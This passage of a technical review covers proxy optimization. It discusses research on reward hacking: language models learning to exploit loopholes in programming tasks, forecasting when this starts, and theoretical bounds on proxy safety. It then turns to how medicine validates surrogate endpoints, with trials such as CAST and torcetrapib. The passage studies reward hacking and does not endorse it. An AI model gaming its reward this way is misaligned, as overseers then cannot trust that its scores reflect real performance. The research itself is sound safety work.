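A forecast of the direction of a change does not give its timing. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the timing of reward hacking in language models trained on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploited a loophole. Policies that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. For the same starting policy, the onset could also vary widely with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

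One simulator stores the probability of a correct, hacking or other response to each problem, and learns from real training runs how each batch of responses changes these probabilities. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the onset of hacking for eight untried training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average and had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual onsets. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, presumably because the onset varies so much from run to run.

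The simulator avoids the need to run the larger model, but it still depends on earlier optimization runs in the same environment. It also needs a detector for the loopholes, so it cannot forecast a kind of hacking that nobody has identified.

### Proxies that can never do harm

A guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimize would have to cover failures nobody has thought of. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy score while lowering the average true reward. They prove that if the set of policies includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either the proxy ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two gives every policy the same value.

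Suppose policies can be mixed at random, the proxy is unhackable, and neither reward is constant. Take a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both, and mix them, using the best one with probability λ. Any other policy has the same true reward as this mixture at some λ = α, and the same proxy score at some λ = β. If α and β differ, a mixture with λ between them is better than that policy on one measure and worse on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. Therefore α = β for every policy, and the two rankings are identical.

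This standard excludes some excellent proxies. Suppose a proxy scores the earlier example's five options, worth 1 to 5, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. It ranks them correctly, so best-of-n recovers the whole possible gain at every n. But switching from the option worth 4 to a coin flip between the options worth 1 and 5 raises the average proxy score from 4 to 5.5 and lowers the average true value from 4 to 3. This makes the proxy hackable, even though best-of-n would never make that switch.

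Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score does not help, because the same theorem applies to them. However, useful unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the third room is unhackable, while one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

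Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy does not have to lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not estimate how much true reward an actual optimizer would lose.

### Where the true reward can turn down

The path an optimizer takes also matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why true reward rises and then falls in tasks with a finite number of states and actions. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. In these coordinates, the average of any reward is a linear function, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

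Inside the solid, the optimizer moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward also rises if its own direction of fastest increase is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can only continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the proxy is x, the true reward is x + y, and policies are limited by 2x + y ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ y ≤ 2. Starting from x = y = 0, the optimizer increases x until it reaches the boundary at x = 1, and the true reward rises from 0 to 1. After that, each further unit of x lowers y by two units. The optimizer ends at x = 2 and y = −2, where the true reward is 0 again.

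Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be in the unobstructed direction. Going further would lower at least one reward within angle θ of the proxy, and that reward could be the true one.

In the illustration, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is 1 at first and 0.45 along the boundary, so the rule stops at x = 1, where the true reward peaks. But if the true reward were x − y, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, continuing along the boundary would have raised the true reward from 1 to 4. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so the rule has to give up this gain to avoid the possible loss.

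In experiments on 30,400 combinations of small simulated tasks, rewards and proxies, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but its caution lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. The proxies were blends of the true reward and another random reward, so 19.3% is not an estimate for proxies used in practice. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and measuring how often a policy visits each state takes a lot of computation in large tasks.

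### Small errors and large losses

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with a better policy. Luo and colleagues cite this result as background to their own. A guarantee based on prediction error would be more convenient than one based on an angle, because developers train reward models to have low prediction error.

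An average over the starting policy's responses gives almost no weight to rare ones. If the policy gives a response once in 10,000 samples, an error of 1 on that response adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error, but an optimizer can make the policy give that response most of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, quantify this effect for methods that select among a policy's responses. They define the coverage C of a comparison policy π as the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses y drawn from π, where π₀ is the starting policy. If π simply restricts π₀ to a set of responses with probability p, then C = 1/p. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error under π₀. For any selection method and any achievable coverage limit C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with this error for which the regret is at least

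¼·√(C·ε²)

For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the reward model's typical error is 0.01, so ε² = 0.0001. With C = 10,000, the regret can be at least 0.25, a quarter of the range. To halve this bound, a developer would have to cut the mean squared error by a factor of four.

The theorem proves only that bad cases exist, and they may not be typical. If errors are spread evenly over good and bad responses, the regret can be far smaller. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure. They also prove that best-of-n can come close to the best possible guarantee only under a stricter coverage condition and with a well-chosen n, and that it can get worse when n is too large. Their alternative method limits how much more likely a response can become, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows.

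### Correlation under the starting policy

A proxy's correlation with the true reward, measured on the starting policy's behaviour, can also provide a guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by a positive correlation r of this kind, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending with less true reward than the starting policy. In one example, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but a policy trained to maximize average speed has its cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic can move freely.

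Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which equals the coverage C of the optimized policy minus 1. Let P be the proxy's gain and G the true gain, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Then

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

as long as the optimized policy does nothing that the starting policy never does. In tasks with many steps, χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action.

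Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case under the same assumptions:

G ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)

This follows from standardizing both rewards, which makes the true reward equal to r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes r·P to the gain. The remainder reduces the gain most when it is lowest on exactly the responses that optimization has made more common for reasons other than a linear preference for high proxy scores. That part of the change has size √(χ² − P²).

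Best-of-n shows how loose these bounds are in an ordinary case. If no two responses tie, its chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For a proxy with normally distributed scores and r = 0.8, the gains in standard deviations are:

| n | True gain if jointly normal | Lower bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
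| 8 | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 1.66 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Even with such a high correlation, the worst case turns negative at n = 22. Knowing only the correlation therefore guarantees improvement under light selection but not under the amount of selection developers commonly use. The last column is already exact, so a stronger guarantee would need more information about the errors.

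Laidlaw and colleagues used their bound to design a χ² penalty and tested it in simulated tasks. Their published median rewards imply the following fractions recovered. The KL penalty applies to action probabilities, as in language model training, and the χ² penalty applies to how often the policy visits each state-action pair.

| Task | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
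| Traffic control | −4,081% | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic policy | −180% | 1% | 11% |
| Insulin dosing | −1,803% | −3% | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | −131% | 18% | 124% |

All four proxies correlated with the true reward at the start, but optimizing any of them without a penalty made the policy much worse. In the insulin task, penalizing changes in action probabilities did not help, because small changes in each dose added up to very different blood glucose levels. The figures for both penalties are optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify without measuring the true reward.

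Liu and colleagues instead trained policies to maximize the worst-case formula itself. These policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the chi-squared penalty, and their true rewards were competitive. The method still requires a value for r, which is unknown when the true reward is hidden. They tried several values of r for each task and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the test included features missing from training.

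Neither method has a guarantee for states the starting policy never visits, because a correlation measured under that policy puts no limit on the true reward there. Some of the trained policies visited such states, and Liu and colleagues excluded those trajectories from the worst-case returns they reported.

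## How medicine tests whether a surrogate endpoint can be trusted

A trial that measures survival can take more than ten years, so medical researchers often have to judge a new treatment by a surrogate endpoint. To test whether a surrogate can be trusted, they study earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. The most useful tests compare treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the true endpoint, because a marker that predicts which patients will die does not necessarily show which treatments prevent deaths.

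Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery to shrink the tumour. They have a complete response if no invasive cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 randomized trials of such treatments, with 11,955 patients. In patients with a complete response, later events such as relapse or death occurred at 44% of the rate in other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the treatments' effects on complete response accounted for only 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival.

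Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for such a gap:

- Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, so the measures go together even if changing one would not change the other. Randomization does not remove this problem, because it balances the treatment groups, not the patients who respond and those who don't.
- A treatment can affect survival directly, for example through toxicity.
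- Doctors react to the marker. If they give more aggressive treatment to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up.

### The surrogate paradox

In the extreme case, a treatment improves the surrogate, patients with a better surrogate do better, and the treatment still does harm. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and uses a blood test as the surrogate:

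| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a normal test | 40 | 70 |
| Survivors among them | 36 (90%) | 56 (80%) |
| Patients with an abnormal test | 60 | 30 |
| Survivors among them | 36 (60%) | 12 (40%) |
| Survivors in total | 72 | 68 |

The drug raises the number of normal tests from 40 to 70, and in both groups, patients with a normal test survive more often than those with an abnormal one. But four more patients die on the drug. If patients had the drug group's survival rates but the placebo group's test results, 56 would survive, 16 fewer than on the placebo. The improvement in test results makes up for 12 of those 16.

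Besides direct harm, the surrogate paradox can arise from unmeasured factors that affect both endpoints, or from treatments that improve the surrogate in some patients and the true outcome in different ones (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). The paradox has occurred in practice, most famously with drugs for irregular heartbeat.

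### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out the conditions that Prentice derived for endpoints such as time to death. Let λ(t) be the rate of the true event at time t among patients who have not yet had it, let S(t) be the surrogate's history up to that time, and let Z be the treatment group. The two main conditions are

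λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The equality means that the treatment gives no further information about a patient's risk once the surrogate is known, and the inequality means that the surrogate does give information about risk. Prentice also required that any effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the true event, which excludes effects that cancel out. The drug in the example breaks the equality, because patients with a normal test survive 90% of the time on the placebo and 80% on the drug.

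Researchers usually check the criteria in a single trial. According to *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, the treatment must have a significant effect on both endpoints, the endpoints must correlate, and the effect on the true endpoint must stop being significant after adjustment for the surrogate. Meeting the last condition is weak evidence, since an effect can lose significance just because the trial is small. Unmeasured differences between patients can also make a surrogate seem to account for an effect that it does not transmit. The criteria also require the surrogate to transmit the whole effect, a standard that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls "probably unrealistic".

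### The proportion of the treatment effect explained

A natural next step was to measure how much of the effect the surrogate explains. Let Δ be the treatment's total effect on the true endpoint. Let Δ_S be the residual effect, which is the effect that would remain if the treated group had the control group's surrogate values. Then

proportion explained = 1 − Δ_S/Δ

*Correcting for Missing Data When Evaluating Surrogate Markers in a Clinical Trial* (2026) shows how to estimate both effects by regression. If the average outcome is β₀ + β₁Z + β₂S + β₃SZ, and the surrogate averages α₁ in the treated group and α₀ in the control group, then

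Δ = β₁ + (β₂ + β₃)α₁ − β₂α₀

Δ_S = β₁ + β₃α₀

and the proportion explained is (β₂ + β₃)(α₁ − α₀)/Δ.

Despite its name, the proportion explained can be negative or greater than 1. In the blood test example, the total effect is −4 survivors per 100 and the residual effect is −16, so the proportion explained is 1 − (−16)/(−4) = −3, or −300%. If a different drug saved 3 lives through the surrogate and caused 1 death through toxicity, the total effect would be 2 and the proportion explained would be 150%.

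*Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) gives three conditions that together keep the proportion between 0 and 1. A better surrogate value must go with a better outcome, the treatment must improve the surrogate, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The last condition makes Δ_S at least zero, and the other two make Δ at least as large as Δ_S. Together, the three conditions therefore rule out the surrogate paradox. The drug in the example meets the first two conditions but not the last.

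Like the fraction recovered, the proportion becomes unstable when its denominator is small. The denominator is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, so the proportion is undefined if there is no such effect. Reading it as the share of the effect that passes through the surrogate also requires the untestable assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both endpoints.

### Two levels of association

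In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and others proposed analysing many trials together. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the control, their model is

S_ij = m_i + γ_i·Z_ij + e_ij

T_ij = k_i + θ_i·Z_ij + f_ij

Here S is the surrogate, T is the true endpoint, and m and k are the control group's averages. The treatment effects γ_i and θ_i vary between trials, and e and f are differences between patients in the same group.

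The patient-level association, the squared correlation between e and f, measures whether a patient who does unusually well on the surrogate also does well on the true endpoint. The trial-level association measures how well a trial's surrogate results predict θ_i. Its simplest form is the squared correlation between γ_i and θ_i across trials, written R². One trial with many patients can give a precise patient-level association, but each trial or treatment comparison provides only one point for the trial-level association.

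Daniels and Hughes had proposed a related model in 1997, in which the true effect θ_i is normally distributed around a + b·γ_i with variance τ². A perfect surrogate would have a = 0, b ≠ 0 and τ² = 0, as Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*. The condition a = 0 ensures that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the true endpoint.

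Researchers can only estimate γ_i and θ_i, and this can create an association where none exists. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten screening trials with 20,000 people in each arm. The surrogate was the number of cancers diagnosed at a late stage, and the true endpoint was death from cancer. Screening had no effect on either, but a simple regression of one estimated effect on the other had an average slope of 0.93 and was statistically significant in 94% of the simulations.

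This happens because late-stage cancers are more deadly. An arm that has fewer late-stage cancers by chance will usually have fewer deaths too, so the association between late-stage cancer and death among patients also appears across trials. In simulations where the screening methods differed in their real effects but the true slope was zero, the regression was significant 17% of the time with 20,000 people per arm and 7% of the time with 100,000. Weighting the trials by size does not solve the problem, but models that account for the correlated errors in each trial's two estimates can.

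### The surrogate threshold effect

Even with a high R², the prediction for a new treatment is uncertain. The statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues objected that, as Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, put it, this uncertainty never falls to zero unless R² is 1, however large the new trial. In response, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. If positive effects are beneficial, it is the value of γ at which the lower limit of the 95% prediction interval reaches zero:

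a + b·γ − c·√(variance of the prediction) = 0

where c is about 2. The variance includes both τ² and the uncertainty in the fitted line.

Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019), in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value*, calculated the threshold for hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative metastatic breast cancer from 16 trials with 5,324 patients. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies. The true endpoint was overall survival, the time until death from any cause. The correlation between the hazard ratios for the two endpoints was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.90.

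Their published hazard ratios are enough to refit the regression. With more weight on the more precise trials and their estimate of 0.009 for τ², the line is

log(hazard ratio for overall survival) = −0.64 + 0.64 × (hazard ratio for progression-free survival)

| Hazard ratio, progression-free survival | Predicted hazard ratio, overall survival | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.29 |
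| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.70 to 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.97 |

A hazard ratio below 1 favours the new treatment, so the upper limit of the interval matters here. Lux and colleagues report that this limit reaches 1 when the hazard ratio for progression-free survival is 0.60. A drug would therefore have to reduce the rate of progression or death by at least 40% before one could confidently predict that it extends life.

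A new trial only estimates the effect on the surrogate, so the whole confidence interval should be better than the threshold. Only one of the 16 trials met this standard. It tested everolimus with exemestane and found a hazard ratio of 0.45 for progression-free survival, with an interval of 0.38 to 0.54. The line predicts a hazard ratio between 0.52 and 0.95 for overall survival. The trial measured 0.89, within the predicted range, but the interval of 0.73 to 1.10 did not exclude harm.

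The threshold also depends heavily on which trials are included. It was 0.75 for the six trials limited to first-line treatment and 0.47 for the twelve that compared a combination with a single drug. For the ten trials that included previously treated patients, no effect on progression-free survival was large enough. The threshold can also change with how the analysis weights the trials. In early breast cancer, *Correlation between pathologic complete response, event-free survival/disease-free survival and overall survival* reports thresholds of 0.731 and 0.887 from the same data under different weightings.

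The same regression gives the probability of harm. If predictions are roughly normal, the probability that the true effect is negative is

Φ(−(a + b·γ)/√(variance of the prediction))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues present a version that allows for error in the measured surrogate effect. At the threshold, the probability of harm is 2.5% by construction. For a breast cancer drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 for progression-free survival, it is about 13%.

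Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate this probability without assuming that the two endpoints are linearly related. They argue that the important question is whether the paradox will occur in a new trial, where the endpoints may be related differently, because a finished trial has already measured the true outcome. They fit a flexible curve relating the endpoints in each treatment group, estimate how much the curves vary between past trials, and simulate possible curves for the new one. Their estimate of the risk is the share of simulations in which the treatment does harm. This still assumes that the new trial differs from past trials no more than they differ from one another.

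### IQWiG's thresholds

IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of new drugs, published numerical standards for surrogates in 2011. They apply to the trial-level correlation, not its square:

- If the lower 95% confidence limit is at least 0.85, the correlation is high enough to validate the surrogate, provided that the underlying studies are reliable.
- If the upper limit is below 0.7, the correlation is too low.
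- Otherwise, the surrogate's validity is unclear. According to IQWiG's *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), one can then still use the surrogate threshold effect if the effects on the surrogate are large enough.

This standard is demanding because it uses confidence limits. For a correlation of 0.95, Fisher's approximation gives a lower limit of about 0.86 with 16 trials and 0.80 with 10.

Regulators have not applied such standards consistently. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 cancer drug authorizations that the FDA based on surrogate endpoints between 1992 and 2019. In 61% of the authorizations, the surrogate had no documented correlation with mortality, and in only 5% the correlation was consistently at least 0.85. Researchers also sometimes accept surrogates on little evidence. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and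 colleagues, 2020) reviewed 91 validation studies. Of the 47 that concluded that progression-free survival is a good surrogate, 15 reported no figures that supported this.

### How the strength varies by disease and drug

The next table applies IQWiG's correlation limits to several published results. The lung cancer figures come from *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* (Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues, 2013). Those for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a slow-growing blood cancer, come from *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues, 2024). The metastatic breast cancer result is the one from Lux and colleagues, and Buyse and colleagues report the rest. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

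| Disease and treatment | Surrogate and true endpoint | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Correlation by IQWiG's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Complete response, event-free survival | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Low |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, targeted drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival, overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Unclear |
| Lung cancer, chemotherapy after surgery | Disease-free survival, overall survival | 17 | 0.92 (0.88–0.95) | High |
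| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Progression-free survival, overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) | High |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, later trials | Progression-free survival, overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Unclear |
| Metastatic breast cancer, hormone-based treatment | Progression-free survival, overall survival | 16 | 0.52 (0.12–0.81) | Unclear |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, first treatment | Progression-free survival, overall survival | 16 | 0.56 (0.22–0.80) | Unclear |

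The interval for leukaemia is wider than the published one because it treats each treatment comparison, rather than each patient, as a data point. Simon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 with an interval of 0.74 to 0.76, which is what Fisher's formula gives if each of the 8,065 patients counts as a data point. The 16 trials provided only 21 treatment comparisons, for which the formula gives 0.47 to 0.89.

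Part of the difference between diseases comes from how long patients live after their cancer progresses. Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progression, so it is bound to agree with overall survival when patients die soon after progression. In the lung cancer trials that added simultaneous chemotherapy to radiotherapy, 2,391 patients progressed or died and 2,305 died. In the German leukaemia trials that Simon and colleagues analysed, 2,484 patients progressed or died but only 1,211 died. Many leukaemia patients receive other effective treatments after a relapse, which can hide the survival benefit of the first treatment. The same process may explain why R² declined in colorectal cancer, where the high value comes from a period with few options for further treatment.

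The association between a surrogate and survival can also depend on drug class. Simon and colleagues measured the patient-level association between progression-free and overall survival with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.52 for chemotherapy-based treatments and 0.91 for targeted drugs. The difference may shrink with more data, because the median follow-up was 41 months for targeted drugs and 72 months for chemotherapy. The high value for targeted drugs also doesn't establish how treatment effects on the two endpoints are related. Mauguen and colleagues warn against assuming that their results for chemotherapy and radiotherapy apply to targeted drugs.

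Other recent results show how much the conclusion depends on the amount of data. For chemotherapy after surgery for bladder cancer, *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* (2025) reports threshold hazard ratios for disease-free survival from 0.46 to 0.66, depending on how many deaths are expected in the new trial. For a Spanish trial that was not in the original data, its regression predicted a hazard ratio of 0.53 for overall survival, and the trial's result of 0.38 fell within the predicted interval of 0.34 to 0.83. In cancer screening, an earlier analysis concluded that late-stage diagnoses might be a suitable surrogate for ovarian cancer but not for colorectal cancer. Long and colleagues re-examined the ovarian trials in 2026 and found that they provide little information either way.

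### Trial-level association and the fraction recovered

Choosing the treatment with the largest effect on a surrogate is a form of best-of-n, with treatments in place of responses. If the effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint are jointly normal across treatments, the correlation identity from earlier applies, and the fraction of the possible gain recovered equals the trial-level correlation. That correlation is the square root of R², so an R² of 0.52 means recovering 72% of the possible gain. A surrogate that falls well short of IQWiG's standard can therefore still be useful for choosing among treatments.

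The 16 breast cancer trials show what can happen without joint normality. Suppose chance draws a shortlist from the 16 experimental treatments, and someone picks the one with the best hazard ratio for progression-free survival. The true value is the treatment's observed hazard ratio for overall survival, where lower is better:

| Treatments on the shortlist | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 83% |
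| 4 | 64% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 5% |

The fraction falls because everolimus with exemestane had the largest effect on progression-free survival, and by far the most precise of the large effects, but its hazard ratio for overall survival was 0.89, close to the average of 0.91. The best observed hazard ratio for overall survival was 0.45, but it came from a trial with only 111 patients and was probably partly luck, which makes the possible gain look too large. The fractions are also rough because one treatment causes most of the decline and the trials used different control treatments.

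The fraction recovered is measured relative to the average candidate, so it does not show whether the chosen treatment is better than no treatment. Suppose each unit of improvement in a surrogate adds two months of life, but toxicity from every drug in the class takes away six months. The drug with the best surrogate result is always the best drug, so both R² and the fraction recovered equal 1. But any drug that improves the surrogate by less than three units shortens life overall. The intercept a in the Daniels–Hughes model reveals this problem, and the surrogate threshold effect accounts for it.

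Besides joint normality, equating the two measures requires that the candidates resemble the treatments in the earlier trials and that their effects vary as widely. An association across several drug classes may come mainly from differences between the classes, and would then be little help in choosing a drug within one class. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* separates the association across trials of the same two treatments from the association across different treatments. A choice among treatments depends on the second association, which trials that repeat one comparison in different populations cannot establish.

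The identity also assumes that researchers know each treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly. Suppose only 81% of the variance in the estimated effects reflects true differences between treatments, and the rest is independent noise. With a trial-level correlation of 0.8, choosing by the surrogate then achieves 0.8 × √0.81, or 72%, of the gain from choosing by the true effects on survival. But survival estimates are noisy too, especially early in a trial when few patients have died. If only 36% of their variance reflects true differences, choosing by estimated survival achieves √0.36, or 60%, of that gain, so the surrogate leads to better choices than the available survival data.

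## What happened when treatments were aimed at surrogate endpoints

Doctors can optimize a surrogate by choosing drugs that improve it, or by intensifying treatment until it reaches a stricter target. Large trials have tested how both practices affect deaths, heart attacks and strokes. In some trials patients did better as the surrogate improved, and in others more patients died.

### Drugs chosen for their effect on a surrogate

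Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether this saves lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, only those whose abnormal rhythms fell by 80–90% entered the placebo comparison, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone compared.

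NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Fainting, new heart attacks and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a trial too small to compare deaths might not have revealed the harm. The organizers stopped testing both drugs in April 1989. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths.

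These drugs probably caused the extra deaths by slowing electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept the result of CAST but argue that doctors have applied it too widely, to almost anyone with a damaged heart. More than three quarters of the patients in CAST had suffered a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. In a later study of patients with stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% on other rhythm drugs. But doctors chose who received flecainide, and probably avoided giving it to the sickest patients. Karakasis and colleagues regard such evidence as a reason for new trials, not for a change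 in practice.

Torcetrapib improved two surrogates. It raised HDL cholesterol, which is associated with fewer heart attacks, and lowered LDL cholesterol, which is associated with more. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007), all 15,067 patients took a statin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. But the hazard ratio for death, compared with a statin alone, was 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 1.2% of patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 0.8% of the others, and that 6.2% had major cardiovascular events, compared with 5.0%. The investigators had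 planned to run the trial for four and a half years but stopped it after a median of 550 days.

The reason torcetrapib did harm is still uncertain. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, but among patients taking it, those with larger increases were less likely to die (0.9% compared with 1.5%). This is only weak evidence that blood pressure was not the cause, because patients whose blood pressure responds differently to a drug may also differ in other ways. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that the drug's intended action, blocking a protein called CETP, was itself harmful.

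Two CETP drugs tested after torcetrapib did not increase cardiovascular events. Evacetrapib also raises HDL substantially and lowers LDL, but Lincoff and Nicholls (2017) found almost identical rates of cardiovascular events with and without it. In the REVEAL trial, published the same year, anacetrapib doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events from 11.8% to 10.8%, about as much as its effect on LDL and related particles would predict. The harm therefore probably came from something particular to torcetrapib, and the large increases in HDL seem to have had little or no effect on cardiovascular events.

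### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Chronic kidney disease often causes anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Patients with anaemia die sooner and have more heart disease. Drugs that stimulate the production of red blood cells raise haemoglobin, and doctors can increase the dose until a patient reaches a chosen level. A trial that compares two target levels therefore measures the true outcome under weaker and stronger optimization of the same surrogate.

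*Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* reports such a trial, known as CHOIR. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease*, report another, TREAT. Teehan and Benz (2011), in *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, compare both with a smaller trial called CREATE. The events in the table are mainly deaths, heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, though each trial used its own definition:

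| Trial | Patients | Higher target, g/dl | Comparison group | Patients with events, higher target and comparison | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 | Target of 11.3 | 125 and 97 | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| CREATE | 603 | 13–15 | Target of 10.5–11.5 | 58 and 47 | Difference not significant |
| TREAT | 4,038 | 13 | Placebo, with the drug if haemoglobin fell below 9 | 632 and 602 | 1.05 (0.94–1.17) |

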